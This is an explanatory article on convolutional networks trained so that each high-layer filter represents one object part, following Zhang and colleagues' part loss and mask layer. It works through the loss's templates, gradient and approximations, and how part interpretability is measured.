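# Convolutional networks trained so that each filter represents one object part, and what this costs in accuracy

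## Filters, feature maps and object parts

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that processes images mainly with filters, which are small grids of numbers, learned from example images, that respond to particular visual patterns. In an image classifier, the filters near the input respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and many of the filters near the output respond to larger things, such as a wheel or a dog's face. Ordinary training does not restrict a filter to one thing, so a single filter near the output may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. Since 2017, researchers have changed how they train these networks so that each filter near the output responds to one part of an object, usually without labels that mark where the parts are.

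Before deep learning, part-based models in computer vision found a face or a car by finding its parts and checking their relative positions. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, cite the deformable part models of 2008 as a successful example. Transformers, a newer architecture that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, have since replaced convolutional networks in much of vision, though not in clinical practice, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026).

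### How a filter produces a feature map

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A typical filter covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels and holds one weight for every number in that window. At each position the network multiplies the numbers in the window by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the filter's response at that position. The window then moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats, with the same weights, until it has covered the image. This operation is convolution. For an input $z$ with $C$ numbers per position, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the response at row $i$ and column $j$ is

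$$y_{ij} = b + \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\;\sum_{d=-1}^{1}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{a,d,c}\; z_{i+a,\,j+d,\,c}$$

In a grey image with one brightness value per pixel, a 3 × 3 filter with weights −1, 0, 1 in every row and no bias detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right. If the left and middle columns of a window have brightness 0 and the right column has brightness 9, the response is 3 × 9 = 27. If the window is evenly lit, the positive and negative weights cancel and the response is 0. If the left column has brightness 9 and the other two have brightness 0, the response is −27.

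The network then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive responses and sets negative ones to zero: $x_{ij} = \max(0, y_{ij})$. In the example, the three windows now give 27, 0 and 0. ReLU makes a response easy to read, since a positive number means the pattern is present to some degree and zero means it is not. It also makes stacking layers useful. Convolutions only add and multiply by constants, so a stack of them without ReLU would amount to one large convolution.

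The grid of values $x_{ij}$ is the filter's feature map for that image. A layer contains many filters, each with its own map, and the next layer takes all of these maps as input. A 3 × 3 filter that receives 512 maps has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights and a bias. Its pattern is a combination of patterns detected by earlier filters, rather than a pattern of pixels.

### One cat image through VGG-16

Much of the work on part filters uses VGG-16, a network that Simonyan and Zisserman designed at Oxford and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups, followed by three fully connected layers. All its filters are 3 by 3, and a border of zeros around each input keeps the output the same width and height. Max-pooling follows each group and halves the width and height of each feature map by keeping only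 the largest value in each 2 by 2 block.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat, 224 pixels on each side. The table shows how it passes through the five groups. The last column gives the width of the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a single value in the feature map. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) calculated these widths for every layer in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*.

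| Group | Convolutional layers | Filters per layer | Size of each feature map | Receptive field in the group's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 pixels wide |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 pixels wide |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 pixels wide |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 pixels wide |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 pixels wide |

Each added layer widens the receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter on top of another 3 by 3 filter depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a third makes it 7 by 7. Pooling increases the amount that each later layer adds. After four poolings, neighbouring positions in a 14 by 14 map correspond to places 16 pixels apart in the photograph, so each further 3 by 3 layer adds 32 pixels to the field's width. Within the fifth group, the width grows from 132 to 164 to 196 pixels.

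The patterns that filters respond to change accordingly. A value in the first group of layers depends on a patch at most five pixels wide, enough for the edge of a whisker. Yu and colleagues arranged image patches by how similarly a layer responded to them. In the first layer of group four, the patches clustered by texture or simple shape, such as slanting lines, animal fur and water. In the last layer of group five, cars, insects and dog faces formed separate clusters, and the filters that responded most to the car patches detected windows, wheels and the bonnet. Work on object parts therefore concentrates on the high layers, those near the output.

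A value in the feature map with a receptive field of 196 pixels can be affected by nearly all of a 224-pixel image, but it depends mostly on the pixels near the centre of that field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) largely explains why. A pixel at the centre of the field reaches the output along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the rim, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In the simplest case the paper analyses, $n$ layers of $k$ by $k$ filters with equal weights and no pooling, the standard deviation of that curve is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. For twenty layers of 3 by 3 filters, the full field is 41 pixels wide but the standard deviation is under 4 pixels, so most of the influence comes from the central 15 or so. Trained networks fit this pattern less neatly, and Luo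 and colleagues found that the region with most of the influence can grow during training. Still, a peak in the fourth row and fifth column of the cat's 14 by 14 map mainly reflects what lies around a point about 56 pixels from the top of the photograph and 72 from the left.

### From feature maps to a class score

The fifth pooling shrinks the 512 maps to 7 by 7, which leaves 25,088 numbers. These pass through three fully connected layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs rather than only those in a sliding window. The first two layers have 4,096 outputs each. The third has 1,000, which are the class scores, one for every category in the ImageNet competition that VGG-16 entered. Softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_{1000}$ into probabilities $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. If the score for a cat category is much higher than the others, its probability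 is close to one.

Training sets all the weights in the filters and the fully connected layers. It repeatedly changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks on 1.3 million labelled images, and training one network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

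Most later projects fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet instead of training one from scratch. They replace the layers that produce the class scores, then continue training on a smaller collection of images with its own categories. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) fine-tuned both the constrained networks and the ordinary ones used for comparison in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that began the work on part filters. The constraint in such an experiment therefore acts mostly on filters that already respond to something, and has to narrow or redirect them.

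### A filter for the head, and a filter for the head and the legs

Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem by comparing two high-layer filters applied to images of cats. The filter from an ordinary network responds to both the head and the legs, while the filter from their constrained network responds to only one part. The following values, invented for illustration, show what the 14 by 14 maps of two such filters might contain for a cat photograph.

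| Region of the photograph | Strongest response, ordinary filter | Strongest response, part filter |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Torso | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Front legs | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Background | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The loss used to train an ordinary network depends only on the probability of the correct category. Heads and legs are both evidence of a cat, so a filter that responds to either can lower the loss as well as one that responds only to heads. How common such mixed filters are in ordinary networks has to be measured, and some filters detect a single part fairly cleanly without any constraint.

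An object part, in this literature, is a region of an object that recurs from image to image. Many parts have everyday names, such as head, tail or wheel, but others do not, because nobody tells the network which parts to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a longer account of the method, that a filter may come to represent a piece of a named part or the place where two parts join. A filter that always responds where a cat's neck meets its shoulder would therefore count as a part filter, although English has no ordinary word for that region. The datasets that researchers use to check the results mark only named parts, either with outlines or with landmarks at the parts' centers. A filter that consistently represents an unnamed part can therefore look worse in an evaluation than it is.

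The definition also separates parts from textures. Fur covers most of a cat, so a filter for fur responds in many places. Zhang and colleagues assume that a shape that repeats across different regions of an object is more likely to be a texture or some other low-level pattern than a part. They allow the left and right eyes to be two parts, each with its own filter, because the surroundings of the two eyes mirror each other but are not the same. In the 2019 paper they also assume that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye are different parts. This assumption is more a convenience of the method than a fact about animals, and other designs drop it.

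Part filters could make a network's decisions easier to explain. If the network classifies the photograph as a cat, one filter may have contributed a great deal to the score. If that is the ordinary filter in the table, the evidence may have been the head, the legs or both, and a person has to inspect the feature map for that photograph to find out. If it is the part filter, the evidence is the part it represents, in this photograph and in the next. This matters most when a network gives correct answers for a bad reason. Zhang and colleagues recall a network that used the eyes to help determine whether a face was wearing lipstick, a connection that can hold in a collection of photographs and fail outside it. Measuring accuracy on test images from the same collection would not expose the mistake, but listing the parts that the network used might.

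### Explaining a finished network, or training a different one

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for making a network's decisions understandable into passive and active. Passive methods, often called post-hoc, analyse a trained network without changing it, for example by computing a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to a class score. Active methods build interpretability into the network's design. Part filters are an active method. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the loss, called the part loss, that pushes each filter in a high layer towards one part of one category.

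Analyzing a network after training leaves its accuracy unchanged, but can only describe the filters it already has. If a filter mixes heads and legs, an accurate visualization shows that mixture. Zhang and colleagues object that visualizations tend to hide such mixtures by showing only a filter's strongest responses. They aimed to make most of a filter's responses explainable. Training with a constraint can in principle remove the mixture, but it may produce a worse classifier. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its highest layer, so if each may represent only one part of one category, a task with thirty animal categories leaves about seventeen filters per animal. Zhang and colleagues expected their constraint to reduce accuracy "a bit" and hoped to keep the loss small. Wan and colleagues list a trade-off between performance and transparency among the challenges on which general surveys of the field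 agree, but that agreement does not measure the effect of a particular constraint.

Two questions apply to every method of this type. Does the constraint make each filter respond to a single part more reliably than ordinary training does? And how much less accurate is the constrained network than a comparable ordinary one? For both questions, the networks should have the same architecture, pretrained weights and training images, because a difference in any of these could also produce a gap in part semantics or accuracy.

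## The part loss and the mask layer

Zhang and colleagues add a part loss and a mask layer to an ordinary network. The part loss is used only during training and is low when a filter's feature map has one compact peak on images of one category and no response on other images. The mask layer stays in the network after training and removes responses far from the filter's peak before the map reaches the next layer. The network still trains with the classification loss, on the same images and category labels as an ordinary network.

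In VGG-16, both changes apply to the highest convolutional layer and to a new convolutional layer on top of it. The new layer has another 512 filters, keeps the feature maps at 14 by 14, and adds about 2.4 million weights. Like the fully connected layers, it starts without pretrained weights. Every filter in the two constrained layers has its own part loss, so describing one filter $f$ and its feature map $x$ after ReLU is enough.

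### Templates for one peak and for none

A template is a grid of the same size as the feature map, with high values where the map should respond and low values where it should not. An $n$ by $n$ map has $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position the part could occupy. In the template for position $\mu$, the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\!\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\; -1\right)$$

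where $d$ is the L1 distance from $\mu$, the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two positions. One further template, the negative template, has the value $-\tau$ everywhere. It stands for an image without the part.

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the values in a positive template decrease with distance from the peak. With $\beta = 4$, they turn negative at a quarter of the map's width and reach their floor at half the width. In a 14 by 14 map, they are 1, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14 times $\tau$ at distances 0 to 3, slightly negative at distance 4, and $-\tau$ from distance 7 onwards. The positive values form a diamond covering 25 of the 196 positions, or fewer if the peak is near the border. At 16 pixels per position, the diamond is about 112 pixels from tip to tip, half the width of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues chose L1 distance over straight-line distance to save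 computing time, and a round template would also work.

The score of a map under a template is the sum of their products, position by position:

$$s(x,T) = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\, t_{ij}$$

Zhang and colleagues write this as a matrix trace, $tr(x \cdot T)$. Their longer account swaps the template's indices, which would compare a peak in row 2, column 5 with the template for row 5, column 2. The form above, from the conference paper, must be what they intended.

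The constant $\tau$ is $0.5/n^2$. Dividing by $n^2$, the number of positions, turns the sum into an average, so the score does not grow merely because a map has more positions.

A 3 by 3 map is small enough to work through by hand. Here $\tau = 0.5/9$, and the template for the centre is

$$T_{\text{centre}} = \frac{0.5}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \\ -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13 \\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

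A map with a response of 9 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has a score of $9 \times 0.5/9 = 0.5$ under this template. Adding a response of 9 in a corner, where the template value is $-0.5/9$, lowers the score by 0.5 to 0.

| Feature map | Centre template | Top-left template | Negative template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in the centre | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 in the centre, 9 in the top-left corner | 0 | 0 | −1 |
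| No response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map with two peaks does not fit the template for either peak well, and it fits the negative template worse than the map with one peak does. This happens because the templates fall to $-\tau$. If they fell only to zero, a second peak would add no penalty.

### From scores to a loss

To turn the scores into probabilities, Zhang and colleagues define

$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{e^{s(x,T)}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x'} e^{s(x',T)}$$

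where the sum runs over the filter's maps for all training images. For the template of the fourth row and fifth column, $p(x \mid T)$ is large for images whose maps peak there and small for the rest.

Each template also has a prior probability, fixed before training. The positive templates equally share a constant total probability $\alpha$, so each receives $\alpha/n^2$, and the negative template receives $1-\alpha$. The published setting, $\alpha = n^2/(1+n^2)$, makes both values equal to $1/(n^2+1)$, so all 197 templates of a 14 by 14 map have the same prior. This is an odd choice because it puts the chance that the part is absent from an image at 1 in 197. In a task with thirty animal categories, a filter for one animal's head should find nothing in most of the photographs.

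The part loss is the mutual information between maps and templates, with a minus sign:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_T p(T) \sum_x p(x \mid T) \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is zero if the map and the template are independent, and it reaches its maximum of $\log(n^2+1)$ when every map determines its template. For a 14 by 14 map, the loss therefore lies between −5.28 and 0, using natural logarithms.

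Zhang and colleagues split this expression into three terms. They use entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\{T^-, \mathbf{T}^+\} \mid \mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\, H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)$$

$\mathbf{T}^+$ is the set of positive templates, and $T^-$ is the negative template. The split comes from determining the template in two steps, first whether the part is present and then, if it is, where.

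- $-H(\mathbf{T})$ depends only on the priors. It is constant, so training cannot change it.
- $H(\{T^-, \mathbf{T}^+\} \mid \mathbf{X})$ is the inter-category entropy. It is low when each map clearly indicates either that the part is present or that it is absent. A filter that responds faintly to everything scores badly.
- $H(\mathbf{T}^+ \mid x)$ is the spatial entropy. It is low when the responses in a map point to one position. A filter that responds to the head and the legs of the same cat scores badly. The weight $p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)$ makes this term matter mainly for images in which the part seems to be present.

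The formula for the spatial entropy is missing its minus sign. As printed, it would reward a filter for spreading its responses, which contradicts the accompanying text and the derivation in the appendix.

### The loss on eighteen photographs

Suppose, for example, that we have nine photographs of cats and nine of dogs, and a filter with a 3 by 3 map that never responds to the dogs. The table gives the exact part loss for four ways the filter might respond to the cats. The best possible value is $-\log 10$, or −2.30.

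| Responses to the nine cats | Part loss |
|---|---|
| One peak of 9, in a different position each time | −0.03 |
| One peak of 90, in a different position each time | −2.06 |
| Two peaks of 90 in each map, at least two steps apart and spread evenly over the grid | about −0.25 |
| One peak of 90, always in the centre | −0.25 |

A second peak removes most of the reward, as intended. The other rows show effects that the verbal description of the loss leaves out, including its dependence on how strongly the filter responds. Multiplying every response by ten doesn't change where the filter responds, but it moves the loss from almost zero to nearly its best value, because the exponentials turn larger scores into more certain probabilities. Trained networks are consistent with this. In a VGG-16 that Zhang and colleagues trained on six animals, a filter's strongest response to its own category averaged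 949 with the part loss and 41 with the mask alone.

The last row is more surprising, because a filter that always peaks in the same place scores low even if it finds the same part every time. When all the cats share one peak position, eight of the nine positive templates have no map that fits them, and the mutual information between maps and templates stays low. The formula gives a higher score to a filter whose peak moves from image to image. This works better for parts of animals in varied poses than for a collection in which every head is in the same place.

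Even in the second row the loss does not reach −2.30, mainly because of the dogs. An empty map scores 0 under every template, so only the sums $Z_T$ distinguish the templates. These sums are large for positions where some cat has a peak, which favours the negative template. But the nine positive templates together have nine tenths of the prior probability, so the negative template gets a probability of only 66 percent for each dog.

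### What the loss does not compare

The value −2.06 in the table depends only on the numbers in the maps. The loss would be the same if the peaks fell on the head in five cat photographs and on the tail in the other four. The sums $Z_T$ link one image to another only through the positions and strengths of responses, and no term measures whether the image regions under two peaks look alike.

The part loss only indirectly encourages a filter to respond to the same part in every image. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it can respond to both heads and tails only if a single pattern of weights matches both. Most photographs of a whole cat would then contain two regions that activate the filter, and the second peak would raise the loss. Training could then lower the loss by dropping one of the two responses. This argument is plausible for parts that are usually visible together,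 such as a head and front legs, but it fails for parts that rarely appear in the same image. If a filter responded to the face of a cat seen from the front and to the tail of a cat seen from behind, it would have one peak in each photograph, and the loss would not penalize it.

It also fails for parts that lie close together. Within the diamond of 25 positions, additional responses raise the score instead of lowering it. Zhang and colleagues allow each eye its own filter, but the eyes in a photograph of a whole animal are often less than 48 pixels apart, which is how far the diamond extends from its centre. A single filter that responds to both eyes then still fits a template.

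The same reasoning applies to categories, because the exact loss contains no category labels. Zhang and colleagues use the positive templates to represent the filter's category and the negative template to represent all others, but the entropy is just as low if the nine photographs with a peak show five cats and four dogs as it is if all nine show cats. Training links the filter to a single category through the way it chooses a target template for each image.

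The classification loss determines which part a filter represents, because the part loss does not distinguish between parts that give one peak. Zhang and colleagues explain which part this is with the information bottleneck, the idea that a good network keeps the information it needs for its answer and discards the rest. They argue that filters represent the most distinctive part of a category, which for most animals is the head.

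### How the mask layer works

For every image, the network finds the position $\hat\mu$ of the filter's strongest response and takes the positive template for that position as a mask. It multiplies map and mask position by position and sets negative results to zero:

$$x^{\text{masked}}_{ij} = \max(x_{ij}\, t_{ij},\, 0)$$

The mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 values in a 14 by 14 map, in a diamond around the peak. The peak keeps its full relative strength, its direct neighbours keep 71 percent, and the outermost positions of the diamond keep 14 percent. If a filter responds to a cat's head with 8.2 and to its front legs with 6.7, the mask removes the response to the legs, provided they lie more than three steps from the peak.

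The mask applies both during training and in normal use. A new photograph has no category label, so the finished network cannot select the negative template for images of other animals. Every map therefore gets a positive mask around its strongest response. If a cat filter responds to a photograph of a dog, a small patch of that stray response still reaches the next layer. Zhang and colleagues accept this to keep the features stable. They note that a filter responds much more strongly to its own category, but that the difference in strength is not reliable enough to determine the category by itself.

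The mask hides a second peak from later layers without making the filter any less responsive to it. The part loss acts on the map before masking and pushes the second peak down. The mask also limits what the filter learns from classification, because the classification loss corrects it only through the positions that the mask lets through. A filter could still respond to several parts even if its masked map has only one peak, so the map should be measured before the mask to assess the filter and after it to assess what later layers receive.

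A later version of the code, published for PyTorch (ada-shen, 2020), instead centres the mask on the average position of all responses, weighted by their strength. This makes little difference for a map with one compact peak. But if a map has two equal peaks eight steps apart in a row, the average falls halfway between them, and a mask of the published width removes both. In this version, a filter that mixes two distant parts can therefore lose its entire contribution to the classification.

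### Target categories and target templates

During training, each filter has a target category, the one whose images activate it most. To find it, Zhang and colleagues sum the filter's responses in each image's map, average these sums over the images of each category, and pick the category with the highest average. Nobody assigns filters by hand, and no rule divides them evenly among categories, so a category may end up with many filters or very few.

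The total counts weak, widespread responses as well as peaks. A filter that responds faintly across most of every dog could therefore be assigned to dogs even if its sharpest peaks occur on cats. The code by ada-shen instead uses the strongest response in each map. It keeps a running average for each filter and category, weighting the old value by 0.9 and the new batch of images by 0.1. When the task is to separate one animal from random images, the code assigns all the filters to the animal.

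With the category fixed, every training image has one target template $\hat T$ for the filter. This is the positive template at the filter's strongest response if the image belongs to the filter's category, and the negative template otherwise. The part loss therefore depends on the category labels, and it trains the filter not to respond to other animals. The choice of position is circular because the filter's own strongest response determines where the part is supposed to be. If that response falls on the background early in training, the part loss strengthens it there, and only the classification loss can correct the mistake.

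### The gradient and its sign

Training requires the gradient of the part loss, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each response $x_{ij}$. Both papers give a formula for this gradient in the main text, but its sign is the opposite of the one Zhang and colleagues derive in the appendix of the longer paper. The derivation is short enough to check.

One map $x$ contributes the following amount to the loss:

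$$L_x = -\sum_T p(T)\, p(x \mid T)\,\big[\log p(x \mid T) - \log p(x)\big]$$

The sum $Z_T$ covers the maps of all the training images, so a change in one of them barely affects it, and the derivation treats it as a constant. The derivative of $p(x \mid T)$ with respect to $x_{ij}$ is then $t_{ij}\,p(x \mid T)$. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_x}{\partial x_{ij}} = -\sum_T p(T)\, t_{ij}\, p(x \mid T)\,\big[\log p(x \mid T) - \log p(x) + 1\big] + \sum_T p(T)\, p(x \mid T)\,\frac{1}{p(x)}\,\frac{\partial p(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

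In the last sum, $\sum_T p(T)\,p(x \mid T)$ equals $p(x)$ and cancels the fraction. What remains is $\partial p(x)/\partial x_{ij} = \sum_T p(T)\,t_{ij}\,p(x \mid T)$, which cancels the "+1" in the bracket. The result is

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} = -\sum_T p(T)\, t_{ij}\, p(x \mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

The minus sign in the appendix is correct, as one of the eighteen photographs shows. For the cat with a single peak of 90 in the centre, the centre template contributes most of the sum, with $p(x \mid T) = 0.94$ and a logarithm of 2.30. The gradient is about −0.012 at the centre and +0.012 in each corner. Training moves every response against its gradient, so the centre rises and any response in a corner falls. With the sign in the main text, training would flatten the peak and strengthen the responses around it.

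Other evidence suggests that the missing minus sign is an error in the printed text rather than in the method. Zhang and colleagues had already derived the version with the minus sign in the appendix of a preprint, though its main text has the same omission. In the lecture slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang writes that the loss "boosts the mutual information" between feature maps and part locations, as the version with the minus sign does.

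#### The approximation used in training

Adding up all 197 templates for each of 1,024 filters would be slow, so training keeps only the target template:

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\frac{p(\hat T)\,\hat t_{ij}}{Z_{\hat T}}\, e^{s(x,\hat T)}\,\big[s(x,\hat T) - \log Z_{\hat T} - \log p(x)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that, after the early part of training, $e^{s(x,\hat T)}$ is much larger than the same quantity for any other template. In the 3 by 3 example, whether this holds depends on the strength of the peak. For a single peak of 90, the values are 148 for the centre template and 0.19 for the next best. For a peak of 9, they are 1.65 and 0.85, so the neglected templates matter. The longer account adds the condition that the prior of the target template is much larger than the other priors, but with the published $\alpha$ all the priors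 are equal.

The approximation is weakest for an image that clearly contradicts its target. Suppose a cat filter responds to a dog with a sharp peak of 90. The target is the negative template, which fits the map badly, so $p(x \mid \hat T)$ is smaller than $p(x)$ and the bracket is negative. The template values are also negative, so the formula, taken literally, strengthens the mistaken response instead of weakening it. The effect is tiny because $e^{s(x,\hat T)}$ is close to zero, but it means that the part loss helps suppress responses that are already weak and doesn't help with the clearest mistakes. When computing the update for images of a filter's own category, the code by ada-shen replaces $-\log p(x)$ with a constant, which keeps the bracket positive unless the score falls well below $\log Z$.

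The sums $Z_T$ and $p(x)$ are taken over maps from the whole training set, and these maps change with every update to the network. Zhang and colleagues estimate the sums from a subset of maps and keep updating the estimates as new images arrive. The later code estimates $\log Z$ from each batch alone, eight images by default, by comparing each map with a mask that belongs to another image and another filter.

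#### The weight of the part loss

The part loss and the classification loss are added together, and a weight $\lambda$ determines how much the part loss counts. In the conference paper and the longer account, $\lambda$ in the $t$-th pass through the training images is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t} \times \text{the average strongest response of the filter's maps}$$

The factor $1/t$ falls to a tenth of its initial value by the tenth pass, so the constraint shapes the filters mostly at the beginning, and classification has more influence in later passes. The second factor increases if responses grow, so the actual decline depends on the filter. In their earlier preprint, Zhang and colleagues did not include the $1/t$ factor and set $\lambda$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ times the average strongest response.

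The two papers also differ on $\beta$, which is a constant 4 in the conference paper but is about 4 and changes during training in the longer account. Instead of one constant, the later code keeps a separate mask width for each filter, so a filter for an eye and a filter for a torso can have diamonds of different sizes.

### Assumptions about objects and parts

The method assumes that each image contains one object. If an image shows two cats, a filter that correctly finds both heads has two peaks. The part loss penalises this response, and the mask removes the weaker peak. In their tests on single animals, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by cropping each image to the animal's annotated bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. These boxes are also labels, although they mark whole objects rather than parts. In their conclusion, they say that the one-object assumption limits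 where the method applies.

Assuming that categories share no parts may be harmless for a dog and a cat, but for a car and a bus it would mean separate filters for nearly identical wheels. The problem grows with the number of categories. A layer of 512 filters would have about one filter for every two of ImageNet's thousand categories. Zhang and colleagues think the choice in such cases is between much larger layers and lower accuracy. In their preprint, they mention filters for parts shared between categories as future work.

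Parts must also be compact. The templates reward a blob of fixed shape around one point, so they suit a head or a paw better than a snake's body or a long tail. Later designs group filters by similarity and don't require compact parts.

The part loss is designed to exclude textures. A zebra's stripes cover most of its body, so a filter that detected them everywhere would have a high spatial entropy. The loss pushes such a filter to respond to one striped region or to something other than stripes, even if stripes are the best evidence that the animal is a zebra. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network is unsuitable for texture patterns, and they restrict the loss to high layers for the same reason. In the preprint, they propose separate filters for a category's distinctive textures, again as future work.

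### Why residual networks were left out

Zhang and colleagues tested four architectures: the earlier, shallower AlexNet and three members of the VGG family. They left out residual networks, which were already in wide use in 2017. Residual networks have skip connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. Each map in a VGG-16 layer therefore comes from a single filter in that layer, while each map after a skip connection is the sum of one filter's output and the outputs of earlier filters.

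The part loss would then act on a sum. It could push the map towards a single peak, but two filters could each supply a piece of that peak, so the peak would not show that any one filter represents a part. Zhang and colleagues give this mixing as their reason and say that they wanted to keep the evaluation simple. The method can still run on such networks. The code by ada-shen supports ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block. In a residual network, however, the result describes a feature map with several sources rather than a single filter.

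## How the part semantics of a filter is measured

A filter can have a low part loss without representing one part, because the loss doesn't compare the image regions where the filter's activation peaks. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their trained networks on photographs in which people had marked the animals' parts. They report three measures. Part interpretability and location instability use these marks, while semantic purity uses only the feature maps. The objections below follow from the formulas unless an author is named, and the pixel counts in the examples are invented.

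### Photographs with annotated parts

Zhang and colleagues used three collections, which cover 37 animal categories if all the birds in CUB-200-2011 count as one.

| Collection | Animals | What people marked | Landmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC Part | bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep | outlines of 107 parts | head, neck, torso |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species, about 11,800 photographs | centre points of 15 parts | head, back, tail |
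| ILSVRC 2013 animal-part set | 30 categories | boxes around heads and legs | head, front legs |

The centres of outlines and boxes serve as landmarks. Zhang and colleagues chose the landmarks that appear most often in the test photographs. Measuring part interpretability requires outlines, and Zhang and colleagues report it only for PASCAL VOC Part.

That collection outlines parts in detail, labeling the left and right eye separately, for example. Zhang and colleagues merged these outlines into four or five larger parts per animal. Cats and dogs have five parts: the head (including the eyes, ears and nose), the torso (including the neck), the front legs, the back legs and the tail. A bird's torso also includes its wings, and its legs form a single part. Cows, horses and sheep have the same parts as cats, except the tail. The conference paper includes horns in the cow's head, but the longer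 account assigns them to the horse, presumably by mistake.

Merging limits what the evaluation can show, because separate filters for the left and right eye then both count only as head filters.

### Part interpretability

The measure adapts one that Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed in *Network Dissection* (2017) to match filters with human concepts. For each filter, they set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of its responses exceed, counting all positions in all images. They then enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.

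Zhang and colleagues use the same 0.5 percent, but draw a round receptive field around each position above the threshold and combine these into one region. They compare the region $S_f^I$ of filter $f$ in image $I$ with the outline $S_k^I$ of part $k$ by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}^I_{f,k} = \frac{|S_f^I \cap S_k^I|}{|S_f^I \cup S_k^I|}$$

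Suppose a filter's region covers 4,000 pixels of a cat photograph, the cat's head covers 6,000, and they share 2,500. Together they cover 7,500 pixels, so the IoU is 0.33. If the same region shares 500 pixels with front legs that cover 3,000, the IoU for the legs is 500/6,500, or 0.08.

The filter matches a part in a photograph if the IoU exceeds 0.2. Its score for the part is the share of matches among the photographs $\mathbf{I}_k$ that show the part, and its part interpretability is the score for its best part:

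$$P_{f,k} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{I}_k|}\sum_{I \in \mathbf{I}_k} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{IoU}^I_{f,k} > 0.2\big), \qquad P_f = \max_k P_{f,k}$$

If a filter matches the head in seven of ten photographs that show a head, and the tail in one of four that show a tail, its part interpretability is 0.7, the higher of the two rates. A layer's score is the average of its filters' scores. If the network distinguishes several animals, only photographs of a filter's target category count toward that filter's score.

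#### The difference from Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues pool the whole data set rather than counting photographs. They divide the sum of the intersections by the sum of the unions and call a filter a detector if the result exceeds 0.04. Zhang and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.2 as much stricter and argue that parts need a stricter criterion than colours or textures. However, the two thresholds apply to different quantities. With pooling, responses in images without the part enlarge the union and lower the score. Zhang and colleagues leave those images out, so responses to them do not lower a filter's score.

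The concepts also differ. Network Dissection compares each filter with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare it with at most five parts of one animal. Bau and colleagues warn that a filter scores badly if it matches a concept missing from the data set, which is more likely with only five parts.

Bau and colleagues also compared their labels with human judgement. They showed online workers 15 images per filter, with the regions of strongest response highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the highest convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, the workers agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 filters. For these filters, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of human-written ones in a second round. This supports the pooled measure with its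 large vocabulary, but it doesn't test the per-image version for animal parts.

#### The effect of region size

In a 14 by 14 map, 0.5 percent is about one position per photograph. The filter's region is therefore often a single disc, whose size depends mostly on the size of the receptive field the evaluators draw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods only approximate the receptive field's size. They use the same round fields for constrained and ordinary networks to keep the comparison fair.

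The size matters because IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. A region of 4,000 pixels can only match parts between 800 and 20,000 pixels, so it cannot match a tail of 500 pixels even if it covers the whole tail in every photograph.

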